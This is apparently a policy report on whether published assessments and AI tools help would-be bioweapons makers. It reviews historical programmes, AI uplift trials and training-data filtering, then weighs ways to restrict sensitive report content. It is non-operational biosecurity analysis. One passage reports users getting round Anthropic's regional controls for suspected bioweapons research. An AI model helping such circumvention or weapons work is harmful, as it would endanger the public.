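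Accounts differ on how far al-Qaeda's programme had got. Leitenberg, who obtained declassified papers from the site, found no sign in them that laboratory work had begun. The WMD Commission, an American inquiry into intelligence, concluded in 2005 that the programme was more advanced than analysts had believed, although it questioned the reliability of some of the reports it used. Its *Case Study* on Afghanistan also found that analysts had been right about al-Qaeda's limited ability to cause mass casualties.

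### Aum Shinrikyo

Tenet was referring to Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that believed the world was about to end and eventually decided to hasten that end. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan and had spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. It tried repeatedly between 1990 and 1993 to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, and apparently harmed nobody. In March 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people.

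*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011) draws on interviews with, and letters from, former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek, who worked on the early part of the study, summarises its findings on biology in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

Aum Shinrikyo chose its first biological agent after its leader, Shoko Asahara, asked his followers what the most potent poison was and one answered "botulinum". A textbook would have given the same answer. But potency was a poor guide for a group that could not make the toxin, and the cult wasted much of its effort trying to.

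The cult was no more selective in its other research. Members travelled to Serbia to search the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers for the design of a machine that could cause earthquakes, and the cult bought land in Australia to look for uranium. It had plenty of published ideas but little sense of which were any good, and an official assessment would have supplied that judgement.

A scientific paper may have influenced the cult's work on anthrax. Two important members said that the cult knew it had only a harmless vaccine strain and planned to make it lethal by "genetic engineering". Danzig and colleagues speculate that they had in mind a recently published technique. Bleek calls the idea plausible but stresses that there is no concrete evidence that the cult had the necessary material, and the work was almost certainly beyond its members.

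Bleek thinks the cult most likely failed because it never had a dangerous strain of either organism. Even with one, it would probably have failed later, since its production and spraying equipment were crude. The head of the biological work had trained in virology and had little practical experience with bacteria. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig says that a properly trained person can follow a recipe in chemistry, but that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel".

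The cult's fear of discovery also held it back. It decided not to buy organisms from legitimate collections because investigators might trace the order. Purchase records can therefore deter a group even if nobody is watching it, and a committee could recommend better records without describing any weapon.

Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, emphasises that the cult failed despite its money, dedicated staff and high motivation. Bleek finds the case less reassuring because so much of the failure was due to bungling, and a more careful group might do better. The cult also kept trying after each failure and eventually succeeded with a chemical weapon.

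After his group's repeated failures to make biological weapons, Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek doubts that the US government planned any such trick. The same kind of warning attracted al-Zawahiri, who had not yet tried to make a biological weapon.

### The Soviet and Iraqi programmes

Governments have more money, time and trained people than terrorists, so they should be better able to use what they read. The Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after joining the BWC. Little public evidence shows how its scientists used particular foreign papers, and the best evidence is about the programme's direction. Ken Alibek and Igor Domaradskij, who both held senior posts in the programme, write in their memoirs that leading scientists cited Western advances in molecular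 biology when they urged the government to expand the work in the early 1970s. Those advances were ordinary research and had not been published as warnings.

Iraq tried twice to develop biological weapons. Its first programme ended in 1978, and the government blamed poor results, according to UNMOVIC (2005), the UN body that inspected Iraq's weapons. A UK Parliament briefing describes little further progress until 1985, when a staff of ten began work at Muthanna, a chemical weapons site. Iraq later told UN inspectors that this group started by studying published literature, then received bacterial strains from abroad in 1986. By 1991 Iraq had produced and stockpiled large quantities of biological agents.

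Published science evidently helped the second group get started, but it can't explain the difference on its own, because the scientists who failed in the 1970s could presumably read many of the same journals. The second group also had imported strains and the support of an established weapons organisation. A government that already has laboratories and staff can act on even a small hint in the published literature.

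### Knowledge that documents do not contain

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a political scientist at George Mason University, attributes many of these failures to a lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into writing. In her best example, Soviet scientists in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent detailed protocols and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan. Her *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* reports that the factory took five years to produce the weapon. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the original institute came to work with them. Adapting the process to the new site then took three years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original.

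No public assessment would contain anything like the documents Stepnogorsk received. If those documents were not enough for a state factory with professional staff, a few pages of general description would help an ordinary terrorist group very little.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concludes from past programmes that gathering the right information and expertise does not guarantee success. She argues that this knowledge belongs to teams and organisations as well as individuals, so a programme can lose it when a group breaks up. Secrecy makes the knowledge harder to rebuild because people who have to hide their work cannot easily learn from one another.

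Kathleen Vogel, who studies how people assess biological threats, reached a similar view by looking at peaceful research. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, credits her with identifying the importance of tacit knowledge to these weapons. One of her cases is the poliovirus that American scientists assembled from synthetic DNA in 2002. Vogel interviewed scientists familiar with the work and found that one part of it depended on practical experience, and that others often struggled with it even though the instructions had been public for years. Many commentators had taken the experiment as proof that almost anybody could soon make a virus from published data.

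Both cases also show the limits of the argument, because Stepnogorsk eventually made its weapon and the American scientists made their virus. The need for tacit knowledge delays people and raises their costs, but a patient government can acquire that knowledge, and a group with money can try to hire someone who already has it, as al-Zawahiri proposed.

### Whether new tools can replace skill

People were predicting the end of this barrier long before modern AI. In 2005 the biosecurity specialist Gerald Epstein told the US Congress that the current abilities of terrorists mattered less than the spread of biotechnology, which would "inevitably" bring weapons within their reach. He was talking about preparations that would take several years. Leitenberg replied that "inevitably" is longer than "several" years, and so far it has been. The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, are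 still the deadliest biological attack in modern US history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*

The argument is stronger now than it was in 2005. Automated laboratories can do some of the handling, companies make biological materials to order, and AI systems answer questions about failed experiments. A customer can use other people's skill, or a machine's, without learning it. The Belfer Center at Harvard warns that combining AI and biotechnology can reduce the expertise, time, cost and number of attempts needed to design or make a biological weapon.

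Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that beginners can't tell when an AI system has given them bad advice, and that even perfect instructions have to be adapted to local water, equipment and staff. She also criticises most studies of new technology for considering only the design of an agent. Production, storage and dispersal need different skills, and a failure at any stage can ruin the project.

Her argument applies more strongly to a written protocol than to a tool that responds to the user. The Russian visitors at Stepnogorsk presumably watched what went wrong and suggested changes, and an AI system can do part of that if the user describes the problem well. It can less easily detect a habit that neither the expert nor the beginner is aware of. None of the historical cases involved such a tool, so they can't show how much it matters. Researchers have begun to measure its effect on beginners directly.

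The barrier also varies between fields. Anders Behring Breivik, the Norwegian terrorist who killed 77 people in 2011, had no formal scientific training and taught himself to build a bomb largely from online sources. He recommended anthrax in his manifesto, but no evidence has emerged that he obtained the bacterium.

If new tools make practical work easier, expert advice about which plan to choose will become more useful to an attacker. The historical record could therefore make a ranked list of threats look safer than it will be in ten years.

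### How much the record leaves out

These conclusions rest on very few cases. Leitenberg lists only four significant efforts by non-state attackers: a religious commune that contaminated restaurant food in Oregon in 1984, Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the sender of the anthrax letters. Only the letters contained a high-quality preparation. The FBI later blamed them on a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who would have had little need for public sources.

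Some famous cases turn out to be false. In 2003 British police arrested a group in London that had copied a recipe for ricin, a plant poison, from the internet. According to Leitenberg, detailed laboratory tests found no ricin in their flat, but a member of the laboratory's staff mistakenly told the police the opposite. Two years later a UN monitoring team still reported to the Security Council that the group had come close to mounting an attack. A committee that repeated such a story would exaggerate the threat and draw attention to the weapon.

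The archives are incomplete as well. Russia has not opened the records of the Soviet military's biological laboratories. The foreword to UNMOVIC's *Compendium of Iraq's Proscribed Weapons Programmes* (2007) describes many aspects of Iraq's work as sensitive because they could help other countries. Withholding such details is sensible, but they would show which publications had been useful.

The surviving evidence probably overrepresents failure. Researchers know about Aum because the police arrested its leaders, and about al-Qaeda's programme because an army overran it. The memo is public only because somebody sold a stolen computer to a reporter. A government that used published science successfully would try to hide it, as the Soviet Union did for nearly twenty years. But a group that read a discouraging report and gave up would also leave no trace, so the record also omits any attacks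 that honest assessments prevented.

### Which effects an official assessment could have

An assessment could plausibly prompt interest in biological weapons. Few terrorists are likely to read a committee report, but a minister or newspaper may repeat its most alarming sentence to millions of people. Leitenberg attributes a wave of hoaxes to official and media alarm about bioterrorism after 1996. Another wave followed the anthrax letters, with tens of thousands of incidents worldwide. Sending harmless powder takes no skill, so the number of hoaxes is weak evidence of how many people would attempt a real attack.

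Skill without intent is far more common. Transformer points out that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, and hardly any recipients have ever attacked anyone. Years of loud public warnings have not changed that. But because so many people have relevant training, a warning that persuaded one of them to attack could do more damage than one that excited a thousand amateurs. The experts can reduce this risk by never describing a weapon as cheap or easy, and by explaining in general terms why people have failed to make one.

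An assessment is even more useful for choosing a direction, since it is meant to separate serious possibilities from fanciful ones. Asahara's followers spent years on ideas that a competent adviser would have quickly rejected. Al-Zawahiri used one book to find others, and a report's carefully selected bibliography could be used the same way.

It is much harder to see how a report without methods could solve a practical problem. It would most likely do so by telling readers where to get help, for example by naming a company that does laboratory work without checking its customers. Al-Qaeda had papers to read but spent its time looking for a dangerous strain and a person who knew how to use it.

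## Experiments on what written information and AI add to a novice's ability

When al-Qaeda's leaders read a general remark about biological weapons in 1999, they had to work out for themselves what it meant in practice. Someone who reads a committee's report today can ask an AI system to explain each sentence, find the research behind it and suggest what to do next. How much this matters depends on how much such help improves what people can do, which researchers have measured several times since 2024, mostly with beginners.

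### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares people who have a source of help, such as AI, with similar people who don't. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to the groups. If volunteers chose their own group, the keenest or most skilled might all choose AI, and researchers couldn't tell whether better results came from the AI or from the volunteers' motivation or skill.

The control group normally has the internet but no AI, because real attackers already have search engines, textbooks and instructional videos, and the experiment should measure what AI adds to these. A control group with no information at all would make almost any source look dangerous.

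Researchers decide in advance what counts as success. A written test is cheap and gives precise scores, but it measures only knowledge. A laboratory task shows whether people can do the work, but it may take months. Scorers should not know which group a result came from, because a scorer who expects AI to help may be generous to AI users.

Researchers often report the result as a ratio of success rates. If 20% of people succeed with AI and 10% without it, the ratio is 2. They also report a 95% confidence interval, a range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes 1, the trial has not ruled out that AI made no difference. In a small trial, the range may also include a large effect, so "no significant difference" doesn't mean that AI is useless.

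### Early planning studies

In January 2024, the American research organisation RAND published one of the first such studies, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Small groups played the part of attackers and wrote plans, some with the internet alone and others with a chatbot as well, and experts judged the plans. According to RAND, the chatbots of the time "did not measurably change the risk" of an attack.

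Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned against treating this result as conclusive. He counts 15 groups of three people, too few to detect a modest effect. The groups also used public versions of the chatbots, which sometimes refused to answer. OpenAI ran a similar experiment at about the same time with 50 biologists and 50 students, and gave them a chatbot with fewer restrictions. AI raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and that of the students' answers by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant, but the difference between them weakly suggested that trained people might benefit more.

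These results are mainly of historical interest because today's models are far more capable. The studies also tested only planning, not the tacit knowledge that past weapons programmes often lacked.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published test of practical work, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and all had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 77 were chosen at random to use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

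Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring a quantity of RNA. Together these resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose unrelated, harmless materials for each step so that nobody could combine the results into anything dangerous. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included useless ones.

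Two couriers collected the samples under code names and mixed those from both groups before passing them on. The people who scored them did not know who had used AI.

The main measure of success was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, joining DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have greatly reduced the success rate or more than doubled it.

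The trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. The AI group succeeded at growing cells more often than the internet group (68.8% compared with 55.3%) and did so about six days sooner. It was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A fivefold effect is therefore unlikely for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

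Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, probably because videos show how to hold and handle things. Over the eight weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced. The public may likewise overestimate how useful AI is to attackers.

An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared beginners who had OpenAI's o1 model with others who had only the internet. It was too small to give a statistically significant result.

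Participants' notebooks and AI conversations from the Cambridge trial weaken many readers' conclusion that it proved tacit knowledge still protects the world from beginners. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined these records for the DNA task, in which people first had to choose the right pieces and a method for joining them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials, but many of them had asked for several pieces, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones.

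Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested any materials, 27 used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. Good written advice could have corrected these 31 people's choices. Only the other 29 could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) did. The remaining 17 failed despite choosing correctly. The 41% figure may overstate how well beginners in general would do after choosing correctly, since the people who did so may also have been better in the laboratory.

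Rodriguez and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and at RAND traced many of the wrong choices to bad advice from the AI. They found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The Cambridge result is therefore weak evidence of what a beginner could do with AI in December 2026, and probably understates it.

Forecasters expected even a large uplift to raise the danger less than proportionately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is only an opinion, and they had overestimated how many beginners would succeed.

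### Virology questions and computer tasks

AI does much better on written problems. The best-known test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 279 questions that virologists wrote about practical laboratory problems. The questions exclude explicitly hazardous material. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and lists several statements about it. The test-taker gets credit only for selecting every true statement.

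Even experts scored only 21.1% on the part of the test that needs no images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems. *Section 2*, an online digest of Anthropic's biological tests, gives a score of 57.4% for the company's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Developers don't all use the same questions, so small differences between scores mean little, but models now score far higher than experts.

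A model's high test score does not show that a beginner could get the same answers from it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific background answered most of the written questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people with technical training worked on longer design and programming tasks, and each had either AI or only the internet throughout.

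With AI, accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, and the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The table shows average scores on four of the tasks, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | Beginners with internet only | Beginners with AI | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 |
| Laboratory problems with human pathogens | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 |
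| Programming task with DNA fragments | 0.167 | 0.778 | No figure |
| Virology design task, with a published paper supplied | 0.582 | 0.534 | No figure |

Beginners with AI beat the experts on two of these tests, though the scores on both depend heavily on ten people. The AI systems often did better alone than when beginners used them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model alone scored 0.492, while beginners using AI scored 0.253. Nearly 90% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty with the models' safeguards.

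The design task is the most relevant to published documents because Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the scientific paper that described the method. AI made no clear difference on this task. The researchers suggest that the hardest part was finding the right source, which participants already had. If so, one well-chosen document can help a beginner as much as a set of leading AI models. But the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions, and some models refused to answer, so the result is weak evidence at best. The paper was also a full technical account, which a BWC assessment would never be.

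AI can now do some of this work with little human help. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, on problems that combine biology with software. The leading models matched or exceeded human experts. One also wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA successfully. The beginners in Cambridge found the same kind of work very difficult, and a robot removes the need to pipette by hand.

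Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that their findings create an attention hazard by suggesting that expertise is no longer a barrier. They published overall results, left out operational detail, and argued that hiding the evidence would delay better safeguards. The experts of the Advisory Mechanism would have to summarise studies like this one. If they wrote that beginners with AI outperform virologists, the statement would be accurate about a written test, but it would also resemble the claims that biological weapons are easy to make, which caught al-Zawahiri's attention. Adding that about 5% of beginners completed the central laboratory tasks, with or without AI, would make the warning more accurate and less likely to attract such interest.

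### What developers reported in late 2026

AI companies publish a "system card" with each major model, describing how they tested it. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with new ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having CB-1 abilities but not CB-2. Anthropic writes that the model's weaknesses limit how well it can replace scarce human experts. In 2025, OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach the level it calls "High" in biology, but noted that access to laboratories and sensitive materials was still a barrier.

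Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 and again decided that its model did not reach CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a newsletter article (Mowshowitz, 2026), quotes the main biological results. Teams used the model for 16 hours on difficult projects, one about viruses that infect bacteria and another about rare-earth metals. In the virus project, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would take 15 working days, compared with an estimate of 8.4 days for Opus 5.5.

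The ideas were much weaker, and no report has scored higher than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited research that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. It was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at telling which technical details mattered.

These findings are more recent than the laboratory trial but less rigorous. Participants can only guess what they would have achieved without AI, and the results depend heavily on a few experts' opinions of written plans. The digest reports that in a separate virology trial, people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors in their plans, compared with 6.6 for people using an older Claude model. That is a clear improvement, but a plan with four critical errors would still fail.

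Hardly any of this evidence concerns trained people working in a laboratory. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with some university biology may gain more than beginners because they ask more precise questions and can recognise a bad answer. These users are also the most able to act on a short hint in a public report. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends starting to design trials with experts now and running new laboratory trials, ideally every six months, to keep up with the models.

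### Removing hazardous biology from training data

Language models learn from large collections of text, so researchers can remove certain documents before training and test whether this reduces what the model can do. If it does, the case for leaving detail out of public reports is stronger.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested removing documents on dual-use biology from the training data of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Developers can train a finished model not to discuss a subject, but it usually retains the knowledge, and a determined user can recover it. Models trained without the documents resisted such tampering better. Withholding text therefore works, at least when developers remove text on a whole field.

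The filtered models could still use hazardous information supplied during a conversation, such as the text of a web page, so filtering protects much less if the missing material is easy to find online. The researchers also tested only harmless stand-ins for weapons knowledge, and they want others to repeat the work with larger and more capable models.

The researchers did not release the documents they had removed. That was a sensible precaution, since a collection of everything a filter flagged as dangerous would make an attacker's search easier.

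One committee report among millions of training documents would make almost no difference to what a model learns. The report would have an effect if a user, or an AI system searching the web, found and read it. If more developers filter hazardous information out of their training data, technical passages in public reports will become more sensitive, because they will contain information that readers' AI models lack.

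### What AI changes about a short public report

These results support two opposite conclusions about publishing. One is that a careful report now adds very little to what an attacker could learn elsewhere. A reader who wants to know how a technique works can ask a model that answers virology questions better than most virologists, so leaving a textbook explanation out of a report protects less than it did in 2018. Under the rule for including a detail, a report that contains the explanation therefore adds less to the chance of an attack.

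Even a short pointer may also add more now than it used to. A reader told that one route had recently become easier once had to search for months to learn more. Vague wording is safe only if the reader can't easily make it specific, and an AI system can find the relevant papers in minutes and explain them at the reader's level. The Cambridge trial offers some support for this, since people with AI started more tasks and got further through them.

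Which conclusion is right probably depends on what the report contains. A report that only gives explanations and background adds little, because AI already supplies them. The late-2026 results suggest that AI is much worse at judging which of many ideas is feasible and which details matter. A committee of experts that ranked the routes to a weapon would supply that judgement, and a reader with both the ranking and an AI system's explanations could do more than a reader with only one of them.

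Because models judge feasibility less well than experts do, published rankings of threats are more sensitive than general explanations, even though explanations look more technical. This weakness may not last. If models learn to judge feasibility as well as experts, attackers will gain less from a published ranking that they couldn't get from a model, but the models themselves will be much more dangerous by then.

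Safeguards also affect the comparison. Anthropic offers the public a version of its newest model with strong biological safeguards and requires organisations to apply for the less restricted one, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If such safeguards hold, an attacker may have to use a weaker model to expand on the report's hints. But developers designed these safeguards to catch dangerous questions, and a question about an official UN document may look harmless.

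Defenders can use AI too. A small ministry's only official working on biological weapons issues could ask a model to explain a two-page warning and compare possible responses, so a short report may be more useful to such a ministry than it once was. The official would have to check the answers, because in the study by Zhang and colleagues, people with AI who said they were completely certain were right only about 45% of the time.

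### A trial of a treaty-style assessment

None of these studies gave people a document like the ones the Advisory Mechanism would write, and apparently no other published trial has. The design task in which everyone received a scientific paper comes closest, but it had no comparison group without the paper, so it can't show how much the paper helped.

A better trial would randomly assign volunteers to four groups. One would have only the internet, and the others would have the internet plus the report, AI, or both. The table gives two sets of hypothetical results for the share of each group that chose a workable approach to a problem.

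| Possible outcome | Internet only | With report | With AI | With AI and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes the report redundant | 30% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| AI makes the report more useful | 30% | 40% | 40% | 70% |

In both cases the report adds 10 percentage points for people without AI. For people with AI, it adds nothing in one case and 30 points in the other. Researchers can distinguish these cases only by running a trial with all four groups.

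The test problem should be unrelated to weapons or disease, such as planning how to make baker's yeast produce a food colouring. It should have several possible approaches, most of which fail for reasons a beginner would not notice. Specialists would write an assessment of the goal in the style of a treaty report, describing what has become easier, which obstacles remain and how soon the change will matter. Each participant would choose an approach and write a plan, which experts would score without knowing the participant's group. Because the subject is harmless, the researchers could use ordinary public AI systems and leave every safeguard on.

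Researchers could also test different versions of the report. One might describe the change in general terms, another might rank the approaches, and a third might add references. Comparing them would show which kind of detail helps readers most, and a committee could apply that finding to its own drafts.

Such a trial would need about 180 people in each group, or some 700 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the 20-point difference in the second row of the table. A laboratory trial of that size would be very expensive, but a one-day planning exercise would be feasible. A smaller number of participants could then try out their plans with real yeast.

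Researchers could give the same report to officials from ministries of different sizes, some with access to AI and some without. The officials would choose measures to control or prepare for the change, and experts would judge whether those choices made sense. The researchers could then see whether a given sentence helped the officials more than it helped the people trying to achieve the goal. At present, anyone applying the rule for including a detail has to guess both effects.

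A trial in which volunteers work toward a harmless goal could not reproduce the secrecy and fear of discovery that hampered Aum Shinrikyo, so it would probably overestimate what a real group could achieve. It also could not measure whether a warning makes someone want a weapon, because the volunteers would have no reason to want one.

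## Ways to divide a report between public and restricted readers

Experts who find a hazardous sentence in their draft can publish it, cut it, present it orally in a closed meeting, delay its release, or give it only to certain readers. States Parties should choose among these arrangements before the Advisory Mechanism writes its first report, because people write differently depending on who will read their work. States Parties could still change the arrangement later. Under the BWC Working Group's 2025 draft, either the Review Conference or the annual Meeting of States Parties could amend the mechanism's regulations, and the experts could recommend amendments.

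### Six designs

| Design | Who decides | Who reads the sensitive part | Likeliest failure | Equal treatment of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | States Parties, once, by adopting a rule | Everyone | A hazardous detail gets out and nobody can recall it | Equal access, but unequal ability to use it |
| Public report with a restricted annex | The experts, when they divide the text | Officials in about 190 governments | A leak, or a hostile government among the readers | Equal if every government gets the same annex |
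| Closed oral briefing | The chairperson and the speakers | Delegates in the room | Delegates misremember it or can't explain it at home | Favours delegations that include scientists |
| Delay until a defence exists | Whoever certifies that the defence works | At first, only the people building the defence | The defence never arrives, or somebody else publishes first | Favours states that get the defence early |
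| Hazard review before release | Reviewers, with or without a veto | The reviewers | Reviewers cut too much, or cut for political reasons | Equal for readers, but depends on who reviews |
| Managed access through a custodian | The custodian's committee | Applicants whom the committee approves | Slow or arbitrary refusals, or a dishonest applicant | One set of rules, which established institutions meet more easily |

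Full publication is the simplest design. Its main weakness is that experts who know the public will read every word may leave their most alarming concern out of the draft, or mention it only informally. A government reading the report then can't tell whether the experts found nothing or withheld something.

A closed briefing lets scientists raise a sensitive concern without writing it down. The International Science Council recommends briefings and informal talks between scientists and diplomats, like the OPCW's "Science for Diplomats" events. These are a good way to explain a published report but a poor substitute for one. The council also notes that scientific advisory bodies have little direct access to national decision-makers, so their influence depends on delegates taking the advice home. After an oral briefing, a diplomat with no scientific training would have to do that from memory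 or from private notes, which might be less careful than an official text. Nobody could later check what the speaker had said.

Most of the other designs also need a hazard review, because somebody has to decide which passages to restrict. Reviewers may well disagree. Before publishing a sensitive paper in 2025, Microsoft and its partners consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, some wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce and extend the work, and some urged restraint.

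The reviewers' powers therefore matter as much as their expertise. As a compromise between individual vetoes and purely voluntary advice, a majority of a small panel could send a passage back once, with a written explanation of who could misuse it and what they would gain. Requiring this explanation would also make it harder to present a deletion made for diplomatic reasons as a security measure. The draft rules don't provide for such a panel. The closest equivalent is the mechanism's chairperson and two vice-chairpersons, but three people can't cover all of biology and AI.

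### How likely an annex is to leak

A restricted annex is the most obvious compromise, and its security depends heavily on the number of readers. If each of n recipients has a probability p of leaking it and they act independently, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as in the unilateralist's curse.

| Recipients | Each leaks with probability 0.1% | Each leaks with probability 1% |
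|---|---|---|
| 25 experts | 2.5% | 22% |
| 190 governments | 17% | 85% |
| 950 officials, five in each government | 61% | More than 99.9% |

The bottom row is probably the most realistic, because an annex is useful only if the foreign ministry passes it on to the officials who would act on it. To keep the total risk across 190 recipients below 10%, each recipient's chance of leaking would have to be below about 0.055%, or one in 1,800. The risk would also accumulate, because the mechanism would report every year. If 25 experts each had a 1% chance of leaking each annual report, the chance of at least one leak over five years would be about 72%.

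These figures are illustrations, because nobody knows p, and the assumption of independence is doubtful, because recipients often leak or keep quiet for the same reasons. Suppose that in four years out of five the annex is dull and nobody leaks it, while in the fifth it embarrasses a major power and each government has a 5% chance of leaking it. Each government's average chance of leaking is still 1% a year, but the chance that at least one of 190 governments leaks the annex in any one year falls from 85% to about 20%. However, the year when a leak is most likely is also likely to be the one in which the annex contains something important.

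Differences between recipients, however, make a leak more likely. For the same average level of care, a mixture of careful and careless governments is more likely to leak the restricted text than 190 equally careful ones. A single ministry with a compromised email system can expose it even if every other recipient protects it.

A different hidden mark in each government's copy might discourage leaks. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) discuss such marks for biological data and warn that a mark has to survive editing and be hard to plant as a "false flag". The second condition would matter a great deal in Geneva, where one government might try to make a leak look like a rival's work.

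### When an approved reader is hostile

The leak formula doesn't account for a government that wants the information for its own weapons programme. Such a government can read the annex and has no reason to leak it, so nobody else would know that anything had gone wrong.

If one of 190 member governments had a secret programme, an annex for all States Parties would reach it. A document confined to a committee of 25 experts, each from a different country chosen at random, would have a 13% chance of reaching that government's nominee. With five such governments, the chance that at least one had a nominee on the committee would be about 51%. The real figures could be higher, because a state with a weapons programme would have scientists with suitable qualifications and a strong motive to nominate them.

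A recent case involving AI models suggests that the danger is more than theoretical. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* (2026) reports at least five cases in which suspected users got round controls meant to exclude certain parts of the world. The company's own account describes suspicions about the users' purpose, not proven weapons work. A government that belongs to the BWC would not have to get round any such controls, because it would receive the annex by right.

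An annex shared with all governments can make matters worse by giving a hostile government material that the experts considered too dangerous to publish, while withholding it from independent scientists who might design a defence. Such an annex is best suited to details that would help a small group far more than a state, such as the names of suppliers that don't check their customers. It is a bad place for an insight that only a well-equipped laboratory could exploit.

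### Waiting for a defence

Microsoft's 2025 paper in *Science* concerned weaknesses in the software that DNA companies use to screen orders for dangerous material. The researchers followed the computer security custom of keeping a flaw confidential until a repair is ready. They worked in confidence with outside partners for ten months. *The Paraphrase Project*, a page by Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, records that four commercial DNA companies took part. According to Microsoft, the team made the weaknesses public only after the repair was in wide use.

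WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* reports that the updated software still missed a small fraction of the test cases. Somebody therefore had to judge that the software was good enough for the problem to be disclosed. Waiting for a perfect version would have kept the remaining companies, and everyone else who might improve the software, unaware of the problem.

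Conditions were also unusually favourable because the people who could fix the weakness were few and easy to identify. A BWC committee would more often have to wait for a vaccine, a diagnostic test or a change of law in dozens of countries. The first states to get the defence might be willing to release the information while others were still exposed.

A delay needs an end date as well as a condition, but the default outcome matters more than the date. The draft rules use a "written silence procedure" to set up temporary working groups. Under such a procedure, a proposal normally passes unless a government objects by a deadline. If States Parties used it to approve the release of a delayed passage, a single government could keep the passage secret, and if they used it to approve a further delay, a single government could force publication. A majority decision by the experts would be safer,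 although it would depart from the consensus rule.

### Leaving the evidence with a custodian

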